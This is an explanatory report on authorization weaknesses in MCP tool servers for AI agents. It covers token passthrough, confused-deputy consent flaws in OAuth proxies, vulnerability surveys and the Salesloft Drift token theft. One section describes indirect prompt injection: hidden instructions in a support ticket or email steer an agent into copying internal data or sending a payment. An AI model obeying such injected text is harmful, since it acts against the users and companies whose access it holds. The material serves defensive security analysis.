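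Glama's *ADR-006*, a copy of a design record, describes an MCP server that connects agents to Nextcloud, a file-sharing product, and lets users choose between two modes. In pass-through mode, the server forwards the agent's access token to Nextcloud and stores no refresh tokens. In offline access mode, it stores refresh tokens and can work in the background. MCP's rules forbid forwarding the agent's token this way, but the design record shows why a developer might want to, since the server then has no long-lived credential to protect or revoke.

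With token passthrough, the agent holds a token that works directly at the database, and so does every tool server that receives it, including a malicious one. The token can't be limited to one audience, because at least two services have to accept it. Anyone who has a copy can bypass the tool server's restrictions by calling the database directly.

On balance, the ban seems right for connections between companies, where a customer can't see how carefully each service handles its tokens. But it replaces a short-lived token that works in too many places with a long-lived one that the administrator may not know about. Token exchange can avoid both problems where companies can arrange it, and MCP's optional extensions, such as enterprise-managed authorization, are meant to make it available to more companies.

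### What the rules leave open

Authorization is optional in MCP. A remote server that supports it should follow the authorization specification, but a server that lets anyone call its tools is still valid, which helps explain why Zhou and colleagues found so many open ones. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should not follow the specification. They get a credential, such as an API key, from the environment, with no discovery, no audience and often no agent-facing token.

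The rules are also brief about how to store upstream tokens. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 security rules require "secure token storage" and refer developers to OAuth's best practices. The rules for elicitation add that the server must protect stored data against unauthorized access and link it to the right user. They don't specify encryption, a maximum storage time or what should happen to a departing user's tokens. They are stricter about consent when an MCP proxy server shares one client ID among many applications.

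The July 2026 authorization rules, the security page and the best-practices guide don't require revoking an upstream token when an agent loses access. The ten standards that the authorization page lists as its basis don't include token revocation (RFC 7009) or token introspection (RFC 7662), though developers can use both. "Managing" the tokens could be read to include revoking them, but the November 2025 text that introduced the phrase doesn't mention revocation.

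The Model Context Protocol's guide argues for narrow scopes partly because revoking an agent-facing token with very broad permissions interrupts every workflow that depends on it.

MCP could require a tool server to revoke its upstream token. One defence of the omission is that MCP governs the connection between an agent's software and a tool server, and the vendor's authorization server is outside that connection. But the tool server is part of the connection, and it is the only client that can use the standard request to revoke that token.

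The harder problem is that the tool server often can't determine when to revoke an upstream token. A disabled agent stops calling or calls with a token that no longer works, but so does an agent whose token expired over a weekend, and MCP has no message that distinguishes the two. The tool server also stores upstream tokens by user, so a rule that made it revoke one whenever an agent was disabled could cut off the same user's other agents. To make such a rule useful, the server would need notice that an agent had been permanently disabled and a record of which agents still needed the token. The March 2025 rules required something close to that record.

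### How common passthrough is

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the source code of 14,353 MCP servers for passthrough and seven other weaknesses. The servers came from MCP's public registry, which listed 21,643 in August 2026. Kraishan fetched up to 40 files from each server that had a usable GitHub repository and searched them using 31 text patterns. Five of the patterns were for passthrough, meaning code that takes a credential from the caller and puts it in the authorization header of an outgoing request.

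The scan flagged 98 servers for passthrough, or 0.68% of the total. Kraishan checked 42 of these by hand and judged 33 to be real cases. If the same proportion holds for all 98, about 77 servers forward tokens, or 0.54% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44% to 0.60%.

This correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for cases the scan missed, so Kraishan treats the result as a lower bound. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scan had found nothing, and two of them (1.7%) contained passthrough. That is about three times the estimated rate of 0.54% for servers. The comparison is rough, because a file isn't a server and two cases are very few, but the true rate could be well above the estimate.

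Some kinds of passthrough are hard to find by matching text. A server might pass the token to a shared library that adds it to the outgoing request several files away, or forward it because of a setting found only in the deployment environment. The scan also can't establish whether anyone can reach the suspicious code in a running server, and the hand-checking relies on one person's judgement.

The scan covered only code that Kraishan could fetch, which excluded a third of the registry's servers. Companies' internal servers are unlikely to be in a public registry. Developers may be most tempted to forward tokens on those servers, because one login system often covers both the tool server and the service behind it.

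Before correction, 2.09% of remote servers had either token passthrough or overly broad permissions, compared with 1.25% of local servers. Kraishan notes that a remote server holds any forwarded token on a machine the user doesn't control.

A server can avoid passthrough without following the rest of the rules. A server that never requires an agent-facing token has none to forward, and it may still use its own API key to reach the upstream service. Kraishan estimated that 6.83% of servers were exposed to the network without adequate protection, more than ten times the figure for passthrough. The census didn't count how many servers held upstream credentials.

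## Square's MCP server and the confused deputy problem

A software vendor that builds an MCP server for its own product already has an authorization server. Having agents register there would be simplest, and customers could then approve each agent separately. But an agent's software often has no earlier relationship with the vendor, so it needs a client ID on the spot, and few existing authorization servers support dynamic client registration, which issues one automatically. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 authorization server endpoints the company tested (4%) supported it. Vendors have reason to leave it off, because it lets strangers create entries in a working login system, which invites spam, phishing and denial-of-service attacks.

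### Why many MCP servers became proxies

Many vendors got around this by making the MCP server an authorization server too. This kind of server, called an MCP proxy server, registers agents and issues tokens to them, and it logs in to the vendor's real authorization server as one ordinary application. MCP also bans token passthrough, which rules out using a single token for both connections and so pushes vendors towards this design.

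Suppose the vendor of the customer database runs such a proxy for its customers, and the sales manager wants to connect an agent to it:

1. Before any of this, the proxy's operator registered it by hand with the vendor's authorization server and got a fixed client ID.
2. The manager's agent registers automatically with the proxy and gets a client ID of its own.
3. The agent's software opens the proxy's login page in the manager's browser. The proxy sends the browser on to the vendor's authorization server, using the fixed client ID.
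4. The manager approves the request. The vendor's authorization server issues an upstream token to the proxy.
5. The proxy keeps the upstream token and issues a separate agent-facing token to the agent.

The proxy never forwards the agent's own client ID, so the vendor's authorization server has a record of only one application, no matter how many agents connect.

Zhou and colleagues found dynamic registration at 1,118 of the 2,428 MCP servers that used OAuth, or 46%, far above Obsidian's 4%. The gap probably arises because Zhou's team checked what MCP servers offered to agents, while Obsidian looked at the systems behind such servers. A proxy offers registration because the system behind it doesn't.

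### Consent remembered for the wrong client

Authorization servers often store consent so that the manager doesn't have to approve the same application at every login. When a request carries a client ID the manager has already approved, the server skips the consent prompt. This is reasonable when each client ID belongs to only one application.

The proxy uses the same client ID with the vendor for every agent that registers. Suppose an attacker registers a client with the proxy and gets the manager to open a login link for it. The proxy sends the manager's browser to the vendor's authorization server with the shared client ID. The manager approved that ID last month, so the server returns a code without showing a consent page. The proxy then issues its own code for the attacker's client and sends it to the redirect address that the attacker registered. The attacker can exchange that code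 for an agent-facing token, and the proxy will use the manager's database access to answer requests made with that token.

The proxy is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It has authority from the manager, and uses it for somebody the manager never approved.

According to the Model Context Protocol's guide to security best practices, the attack needs four conditions: the proxy uses a fixed client ID upstream, it lets clients register dynamically, the upstream authorization server stores consent in a browser cookie, and the proxy itself doesn't ask the user to consent to each client. The proxy's developer controls only some of these, because the upstream service may belong to another company and storing consent is normal.

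Most of MCP's other login checks don't stop this attack, because they protect legitimate clients from malicious servers, and here the client is malicious. PKCE checks that whoever exchanges the code also started the login, and the attacker did both. The token passes the audience check because the proxy issued it for use at the proxy. The issuer check runs inside the client, so the attacker can leave it out.

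### The Square case

Square processes payments for shops and restaurants. Its MCP server let agents query merchant data, process transactions and manage payment settings. The server used one fixed client ID when it sent users to Square's authorization server.

Square had added a consent page to the MCP server, so a new client needed approval there even when the authorization server skipped its own consent prompt. But Obsidian Security found that the MCP server didn't check whether the person who approved the client was the same person who completed the login. An attacker could approve a client at the MCP server, and the victim's browser could then complete the login at the authorization server, where the victim's earlier consent still applied, without the victim ever seeing the MCP server's consent page.

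An attacker could exploit anyone who had previously connected an agent to Square's MCP server by getting them to click one malicious link. The attacker would then have whatever permissions the victim had given the MCP server, which could include reading transaction history and bank account details. Obsidian demonstrated this with a test client and describes no attack on real merchants.

When the researchers reported the flaw, they learned that somebody else had already reported it. Square's first fix restricted the redirect addresses that a client could register, so a new client could no longer have codes sent to an arbitrary website. But the fix checked addresses only at registration, so existing clients kept their old addresses, and the attack still worked with those. This is an easy mistake to make, since the registration code is the obvious place to add the check.

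Obsidian reported this and similar flaws in several companies' servers in July and August 2025, and says that vendors had fixed them by late September. The June 2025 edition of MCP's best-practices guide already had an entry on confused deputies in proxy servers. On 25 November 2025, the maintainers added more explicit instructions on consent, cookies and the checks that connect them.

Another MCP server in Obsidian's research, whose owner the company doesn't name, had no consent page, and the vendor's authorization server trusted it as an application that didn't need consent. The MCP server also used token passthrough. The token an attacker could obtain contained an access key for the vendor's API, so the attacker could have called the API directly, even if the vendor had taken the MCP server offline.

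### What each defence stops

The Model Context Protocol's guide addresses the original flaw by requiring user consent for each client. A proxy must keep a list of the client IDs that each user has approved, and check it before sending the browser upstream. If the client isn't on the list, the proxy must show a consent page with the client's name, the upstream permissions it requests and its redirect address. The proxy must also prevent other websites from embedding the page, since they could trick a user into clicking "approve" without seeing it.

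Obsidian found that some servers asked for consent but showed a generic page without the client's name or redirect address. A user who has just clicked a link about connecting an agent may well approve the request. The name alone is weak evidence of the client's identity, because a client chooses its own name when it registers. The redirect address is harder to fake, since it determines where the authorization code goes. For clients that identify themselves with metadata documents, the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires authorization servers to show the hostname of the redirect address.

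A consent page doesn't help if one person can approve the client and another can finish the login, as in the Square case. The proxy can prevent this by tying the whole login to one browser. After the user approves the client, the proxy generates a random value called the state, stores a copy linked to a cookie in that browser, and sends the state upstream with the login request. The upstream authorization server returns the state along with its authorization code. The proxy rejects the login if the returning browser doesn't have the matching cookie, which is the case when a victim opens a login that somebody else started.

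The guide says the proxy must not set this cookie until the user has approved the client, because setting it earlier makes the consent page ineffective. Each state value should work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes.

The cookie used for session binding isn't tied to a particular user, because the proxy typically doesn't know who the user is at this stage. If an attacker can plant their own cookie in the victim's browser, the proxy's comparison succeeds. Browsers normally let one subdomain set cookies that a company's other subdomains will receive, so a security hole in a forgotten marketing site could let an attacker plant the cookie. Obsidian demonstrated this attack against the MCP server of Wix, a website builder, by simulating control of a Wix subdomain on the researchers' own machine. The test showed that Wix's cookie didn't protect against such a hole, but it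 didn't show that any Wix subdomain had one.

A cookie whose name begins with `__Host-` prevents this. Browsers accept such a cookie only from the exact host that will use it, so another subdomain can't plant one. The guide requires the prefix on cookies that track consent, along with settings that keep scripts from reading them and browsers from sending them over unencrypted connections. Each cookie must also be tied to a specific client ID, because one that recorded only that the user had consented to something would recreate the original flaw inside the proxy.

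Restricting redirect addresses limits where a stolen code can go, even if every consent check fails. Obsidian saw servers that accepted only addresses on the user's own computer, addresses that open a known desktop application, or domains that the operator had approved in advance. An attacker with an ordinary website can't receive a code from such a server, though a malicious program on the victim's computer still might. The restriction also has to cover existing registrations, as Square discovered, and the developer of a new web-based agent must ask each operator for approval.

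All four defences work at the proxy and leave the underlying cause in place. That cause would go away if each client had its own ID at the upstream authorization server, because remembered consent would then apply only to that client. Client ID Metadata Documents make this possible without open registration, and Obsidian expects them to lead more vendors to build MCP support into their own products. When Obsidian did its research, only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers supported them. A proxy that accepted metadata documents from any domain but kept using a single client ID upstream would still need its own consent page.

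### The same flaw in a shared library

Many developers don't write the proxy code themselves. GitHub's advisory *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (29 October 2025) described the original flaw in FastMCP, a widely used Python framework for building MCP servers.

The advisory's example uses Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations. Entra ID doesn't support dynamic client registration, so a FastMCP server registers agents itself and presents one fixed client ID to Microsoft. Entra ID asks for consent only once unless someone revokes it. The proof of concept was the standard sample from FastMCP's documentation, so a developer who followed the instructions correctly could have ended up with a vulnerable server. The advisory rated the flaw high severity, and version 2.13.0 fixed it.

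Two related flaws followed within seven months. GitHub's *FastMCP* (2026), published on 31 March, reported that the proxy didn't properly verify the user's consent when a code came back from GitHub's login service. That service skips its consent page for applications the user has approved before. The flaw resembles the gap at Square between approving a client and finishing the login. Version 3.2.0 fixed it, according to OSV's *FastMCP* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database.

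In May 2026 the security company Aikido published *fastmcp is vulnerable to Confused Deputy*, which describes a flaw in fastmcp versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4. In some configurations, the consent page could reuse a remembered approval without asking the user, even when another website had sent the browser there. Version 3.3.0 checks a browser header that shows where the navigation came from, and asks the user again if the request came from another site or the header is missing.

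Each time, someone had to choose between remembering consent and asking again, and remembering it, the more convenient choice, reopened a path for attackers. One fix to a shared library can repair many servers, but each operator still has to install it.

### How common such flaws are

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure these problems. They searched Shodan and FOFA, two engines that index internet-connected machines, and got 28,715 candidate addresses. A script sent each one an MCP greeting, and 7,973 replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

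The figure of 40.55% for servers that let anyone use their tools comes from this larger group of 7,973. It covers only servers that a search engine can find, so it leaves out those inside company networks. It may also count some deployments more than once. The researchers first removed duplicates by network address, but when they later examined the 1,118 servers with dynamic registration more closely, they discarded 387 as redundant, often because several addresses led to the same deployment. They didn't examine the open servers this way.

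For the detailed tests, the researchers needed servers where a stranger could register, log in and finish the whole process. After removing duplicates, they excluded 32 servers that turned out to need no login, 7 that behaved abnormally and 573 that they couldn't test, including 316 with strict company access controls. That left 119 servers. They connected to each with an ordinary coding assistant, recorded the traffic, and ran a tool that looked for nine kinds of flaw by reading the traffic and sending altered requests. The tool raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked them all, confirmed 325, and found one flaw that the tool had missed.

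Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw.

| Flaw | Servers, out of 119 |
| --- | --- |
| Accepts any redirect address from an anonymous client | 114 |
| Lets a client skip PKCE or use a weaker form | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user the redirect address | 72 |
| Doesn't compare the redirect address strictly with the registered one | 28 |
| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Requires PKCE from agents but doesn't use it upstream | 12 |
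| Accepts altered information about where to send the result | 7 |
| Accepts the same authorization code twice | 6 |
| Uses a missing or predictable state value | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the confirmed total, so at least one published figure must be slightly wrong. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

Going by the first and third rows, at least 67 servers accept any redirect address and don't show it to the user. Users of those servers have little chance of noticing that a code is about to go to a stranger. Accepting any redirect address is less serious on its own, because a clear consent page can still let the user refuse. Seven of the nine entries the researchers obtained in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concern this kind of open registration.

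The study found that 81 of the 119 servers act as clients of an upstream service, typically with a fixed client ID, and that all 119 let clients register dynamically. That covers two of the four conditions in MCP's guide. The study didn't count how many servers have the exact flaw from the FastMCP advisory or test whether each upstream service remembers consent, so 81 is closer to an upper limit on that count than an estimate of it.

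The choice of sample also limits the headline result that every server had a flaw. The researchers tested only servers with dynamic registration, which lets strangers register with them, so the study can't show how common the flaws are on other servers. The 119 tested servers make up about 5% of the OAuth-using servers they found. They couldn't test another 316 because of company access controls, and those are probably better protected than average. The researchers also had to stop before taking over any real account, so most of the 325 flaws are confirmed missing checks, not complete attacks.

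A proxy must keep track of which client a login belongs to while the user logs in to the upstream service. Of the 81 servers with an upstream login, 40 put this information in the state value, which passes through the user's browser. Seven of those 40 accepted the information after the researchers had changed it, a problem specific to proxies. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the information on the server and putting only a random reference in the state value.

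### What disabling the victim's agent leaves in place

Suppose an attacker has used the remembered-consent flaw against the sales manager. The proxy now has two clients that can act for the manager: the agent the manager approved and the attacker's client. Each has its own client ID and agent-facing token, but both depend on the manager's consent upstream.

If the company notices odd queries and disables the manager's agent, the attacker's client keeps working. The proxy still accepts the client's token because it is genuine, current and issued for the proxy. Unlike the thief in the earlier example of theft from the tool server, this attacker never sees the upstream token and doesn't need a copy of it.

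| Action | The manager's agent | The attacker's client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company disables the manager's agent | Loses access | Keeps access |
| The proxy's operator fixes the consent flaw | No change | Keeps any tokens it already has |
| The proxy's operator deletes the attacker's registration and cancels its tokens | No change | Loses access |
| The manager withdraws the grant at the upstream service | Loses access | Loses access, at the latest when the current upstream access token expires |

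The second row is easy to overlook. A new consent page checks logins, so it doesn't stop an attacker who has already logged in. Unless the operator also cancels the tokens that suspicious clients obtained before the fix, those clients keep their access until the tokens expire, or longer if the proxy gave them refresh tokens. The FastMCP server in the GitHub advisory offers refresh tokens to clients that register with it.

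The manager probably can't find the attacker's client. The upstream list of connected applications shows only the proxy, which the manager recognises and may still want. Only the proxy has different names for the two clients. MCP's guide requires a list of approved clients, which could help, but it doesn't require the operator to show users that list or let them remove a client from it. The list also wouldn't include a client that bypassed the consent check.

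Withdrawing the upstream grant works, but it also cuts off every legitimate agent the manager had connected through the proxy. The upstream service then has to ask for consent again, which gives the manager some protection against another malicious link. But the new consent page would name the proxy, not the client behind it, so the manager might still approve the request.

The company's administrator has even less control, because the proxy itself issues the tokens that agents use. Disabling an agent in the company's login system may not affect those tokens. Some vendors have begun to offer a separate control. Asana, which sells project-management software, lets administrators on its most expensive plans allow or block MCP clients, according to its developer documentation. They can do this for individual clients on the current version of its server, but all clients of the earlier beta version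 count as one application.

### A server that doesn't check the caller's rights

The confused deputy problem can also occur without a hostile client registration, as in the earlier example of the junior employee and the shared service account. On a server that many companies use, the same missing check can let a legitimate user get another company's data.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists failure to separate customers' data and bypassing of consent at a proxy as different threats. The distinction is useful because they need different fixes. Per-client consent does not stop a server from giving an approved user the wrong company's records.

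Asana had an exposure of roughly this kind in 2025, although its cause isn't public. The company released its MCP server on 1 May, then found a bug on 4 June and took the server offline the same day. In a notice to customers quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana said the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the MCP server. The information could include projects, teams and tasks. Asana said nobody had hacked its systems, and UpGuard found no indication that other customers had viewed the data. Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025).

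Asana's statement is consistent with a server that had one broad account and didn't check the caller's rights, but also with other errors, such as a cache that returned one customer's results to another. There is no way to tell which error occurred without the company's technical report, which it offered to customers on request.

No administrator at an affected company could have stopped the exposure by disabling an agent, because the data could have gone out through another company's agent that was working normally. Only Asana could fix the problem, and it kept the server offline until 17 June, according to the copy of its status page in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). On that page, Asana described the outage as maintenance for the first eleven days and acknowledged the bug only on 16 June, the day it notified customers. Each customer then had to reconnect manually. Since Asana could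 do little else about data that had already left, it also asked customers to look through what they had received from the MCP server and delete anything that belonged to another organisation.

### An agent steered by what it reads

An agent can itself become the confused deputy through indirect prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in the material it reads. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines this by two conditions: the agent follows instructions from a source without authority to give them, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. The second condition excludes legitimate cases, such as an agent following the steps in a checklist because a manager asked it to.

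In June 2025 researchers at the security company Cato demonstrated such an attack (summarised in Willison, 2025) on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for handling support tickets. An outsider submits a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee uses an AI tool on the ticket, the instructions run with the employee's internal privileges. The agent can then copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

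*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) compares this with the classic confused deputy and finds three differences. A language model decides what to do, so the same input may not produce the same action each time. The authority comes from several places, including the user, the company that deployed the agent and the services it calls. And the hostile request arrives as text in a document or email, whereas Hardy's user had to type a file name into a command.

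In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without saying that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, since it cannot detect that the request came from an email.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that a control outside the model should check each action against the task the user gave. They accept that training can make models less likely to follow such instructions, but regard it as a first filter because it offers no guarantee and leaves no record of a decision. Hardy's preferred solution, capabilities, would go further, because an agent given only a reference for reading the inbox could not make a payment, whatever the email said. None of the systems Surapani and colleagues reviewed uses capabilities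 all the way from the user to the final service, and nobody has worked out how to derive the right capabilities from a task described in ordinary language.

The defences for proxies don't apply to a steered agent, since the user did approve the client and it makes the requests from the right browser session with a valid token. Revocation works better than it does against a hostile client, because the outsider who wrote the support ticket has no token and can act only through the employee's agent. Once the company disables that agent and stops any jobs it has already started, the outsider can do nothing more unless another agent reads the same ticket.

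## The Salesloft Drift token theft of August 2025

In August 2025 thieves copied customer records from the Salesforce systems of hundreds of companies. They used working upstream tokens stolen from a single supplier, the sales-software company Salesloft, so they didn't need to steer an agent or get anyone to click a link.

### What Drift was and what it stored

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and turn them into sales leads. Salesloft bought the company behind it in 2024, according to The Record. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up other companies' websites, used Drift to let visitors to its own site contact it (Cloudflare, 2025).

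Many companies that used Drift kept their customer records in Salesforce, an online product for tracking customers, sales and support requests. They connected the two so that chats would reach the sales team's records. As in the contracts example, an administrator approved the connection once, and Drift kept the access and refresh tokens from Salesforce so that it could deal with visitors at any hour.

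Customers could also connect Drift to many other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI (Krebs on Security, 2025). Some connections used OAuth, and others used API keys that customers had pasted into Drift's settings. Salesloft claimed more than 5,000 customers across its products, so its systems were an unusually good place to look for other companies' credentials.

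### How the thieves got the tokens

The break-in began months before the thefts. From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept its code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to findings by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, published on the now-combined company's security page, Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Mandiant's closing summary adds that the intruder searched for secrets and copied some that Salesloft's software read from its environment settings.

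The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. When CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that September, Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder entered either the GitHub account or the AWS systems. The intruder could have used secrets copied from GitHub to get into AWS, but Salesloft's notices don't confirm this.

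CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline. The connection is that Salesloft stored the tokens for an agent product. The investigators don't describe the chatbot misbehaving or anyone manipulating it through a conversation. The thieves bypassed it and sent requests to Salesforce from their own machines. The same theft would have worked against a supplier whose product contained no AI.

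### From first access to clean-up

Most of the dates below come from Clari/Salesloft, Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) and Google's report on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Cloudflare and Workday each published the date they learned of the problem.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 August | Earliest known theft from a Salesforce system |
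| 9 August | Thieves use other Drift tokens to read email in some Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Latest known theft from a Salesforce system |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Cloudflare and Workday learn of the problem |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 28 August | Google reports the email access; Salesforce disables Drift's connection, then all of Salesloft's |
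| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores Salesloft's connections, except Drift's |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online |

Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which is the figure usually given for the scale of the attacks. CyberScoop includes the login company Okta in the 700 even though Okta blocked the attempt, so the figure is not a count of confirmed breaches. By the time of CyberScoop's article, nearly 40 companies had publicly said they were caught up in the attacks, and more than 20 of them sold security products. Salesforce's first notice mentioned only "a small number" of customers.

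SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) gives a similar number, up to 700 victims, but for a year-long campaign that also used fake apps and other suppliers, so it isn't a second count of Drift's victims. SC Media attributes the whole campaign to ShinyHunters, an extortion group. In September 2025 a Google analyst told Krebs on Security that there was no compelling evidence for that, so either stronger evidence has emerged since or the name is being used more loosely.

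### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare published a log of what the thieves did in its Salesforce system. They first logged in at 22:14 UTC on 12 August with the Drift integration's credential and listed the kinds of records the system held. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare organised its support tickets, counted its accounts and users, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow.

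The attackers came back on 16 August to count Cloudflare's tickets. At 11:11 the next morning they logged in from a new address and started a bulk export, which took just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide it, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from its remaining logs. The attackers took the subject lines and text of the tickets, plus customers' contact details, but no attachments.

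The log shows four logins over five days. An access token usually expires sooner than that, so the thieves could probably renew their access or collect fresh tokens. Salesloft doesn't say which in its notices.

The revocation on 20 August came three days after the export. Cloudflare heard about the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August. Salesloft had posted a public notice on the 20th, but Cloudflare had no reason to think the notice concerned its own data. Krebs on Security points out that Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without telling them about the stolen tokens.

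### Why passwords and staff offboarding didn't help

People logging in prove their identity with a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone. An administrator had done this when connecting Drift to Salesforce, perhaps years earlier. After that, Salesforce checked only the token, so the thieves needed neither a password nor a code.

Resetting the administrator's password wouldn't normally have helped either, because the grant is separate from the password. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) makes this point about another campaign, in which callers persuaded employees to approve a malicious app. The Drift attackers used tokens from a legitimate app instead, but these get past the same defences.

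Disabling the accounts of departing employees would not have affected Drift's access at Cloudflare, because Drift had its own user account in Salesforce. Companies also have to remove a supplier's access when they stop using its product, which is harder to finish. The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but the token still worked in August. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that the company had planned to retire the token by the end of the month and was waiting to be sure that nothing still used it.

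Zscaler and SpyCloud had both stopped using Drift, the equivalent of switching the agent off, but each ended the Drift token's access only after learning of the incident. Leaving the token active was a sensible way to avoid breaking something, but it exposed Zscaler's customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases.

Okta still used Drift, and the thieves also tried its token, which was valid. Okta reported in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that the attempts failed because it had restricted which internet addresses could connect to its Salesforce system. Few companies set up this restriction for every supplier. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, described days and weeks of testing, and many online services don't offer the setting.

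Okta also recommends DPoP, one way of tying tokens to a client's cryptographic key, and sells products that support it. Its protection would have depended on where Salesloft kept the keys, because the intruder had been inside Drift's AWS systems and could have taken any keys stored there along with the tokens. Address restrictions have a similar weakness if a thief can send requests from the supplier's servers.

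### Who could revoke what

Control over Drift's access was split between Salesloft, the services it connected to and the customers.

| Who acted | What they cancelled | What still worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salesloft and Salesforce, 20 August | Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Drift's tokens and keys for other services |
| Google, announced 28 August | Drift Email tokens of the affected users, and the connection between Drift and Google Workspace | Drift's credentials for services outside Google |
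| Salesforce, 28 August | Drift's connections to Salesforce and to its Slack and Pardot products, then all Salesloft connections to Salesforce | Drift's credentials for other companies' services |
| Salesloft, by 5 September | The affected OAuth tokens, by replacing its client keys | API keys that customers had given Drift |
| Each customer | Its own API keys, one service at a time | Any keys in the stolen records |

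The first revocation covered only Salesforce because that was where Salesforce's security team had noticed the misuse, as unusual activity on Drift's connection. In its 20 August notice, Salesloft told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them, and it repeated this in a later update. Google's 26 August report included the statement and attributed it to Salesloft.

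Two days later Google issued a correction, saying that a thief had used tokens for Drift Email, another Drift integration, to read mail in what it called a very small number of Workspace accounts on 9 August. Elastic, a search-software company, found that its Salesforce system was untouched but that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts. The email tokens apparently stayed valid for about a week after the first revocation. Salesforce couldn't cancel them because Google had issued them, and Salesloft hadn't yet treated them as stolen.

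In hindsight, it would have been safer on 20 August to assume that the thieves had every credential Drift stored. On 28 August, Google told customers to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Acting on that assumption earlier would have broken many connections at a time when Salesloft had evidence of misuse at only one service.

Another weakness of the 20 August notice was that customers who followed it gave Drift new Salesforce tokens to store before Mandiant had examined the system the old ones were stolen from. Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, though its summary doesn't specify what the intruder did after 20 August. According to the FBI, the revocation ended the thieves' access to Salesforce through Drift, and Salesloft saw no continuing malicious activity. The new tokens may have been safe, but customers had no way of knowing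 that when they reconnected Drift.

Salesforce removed that risk on 28 August by disabling Drift's connection. Later that day it also cut off Salesloft's main sales platform, where Mandiant eventually found only limited reconnaissance. For ten days, sales teams couldn't import Salesforce records into Salesloft, and their activity in Salesloft didn't reach Salesforce. Salesloft then had to reconcile each customer's data before turning the connection back on. *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), a log on Salesloft's status page, shows the incident as open until 29 October.

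Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys Drift used to identify itself, but it couldn't cancel API keys that customers had created at other services. It asked customers to revoke those keys at each service and create new ones. Any key a customer overlooked would have kept working, even while Drift was offline.

### Keys inside the stolen records

The thieves seem to have wanted the records mainly for the credentials in them. Larsen and colleagues report that the thieves searched the stolen data for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support tickets are a likely place to find credentials, because a customer with a technical problem may paste in a log or configuration file that contains a working key.

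Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send keys, but it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens when it searched its stolen tickets. Customers had created these tokens separately from Drift's grant, so revoking every Drift token would not have disabled them. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of the 104 tokens and replaced them all.

Cloudflare could change these credentials because it had issued them, but if a customer had pasted in a password or key for another company's service, only the customer or that company could change it. Cloudflare therefore told customers on 2 September to treat anything they had ever shared in a support ticket as compromised. Each customer then had to read through its old tickets to find out what it had shared.

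At 11:51 on 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the thieves tried to verify a Cloudflare API token using TruffleHog, a free tool that scans data for secrets. The token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from, but suggests that the thieves may have found it in another Drift customer's data. Google advised victims to run TruffleHog on their own records, and to search for words such as "password" and for "AKIA", the letters that begin the identifier of a long-term AWS key.

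After the theft, Cloudflare disconnected every outside product, not only Drift, from Salesforce. It reconnected them one at a time with new secrets and began replacing those secrets weekly. It also changed its credentials for other outside services, in case something in the stolen tickets could be used to access them.

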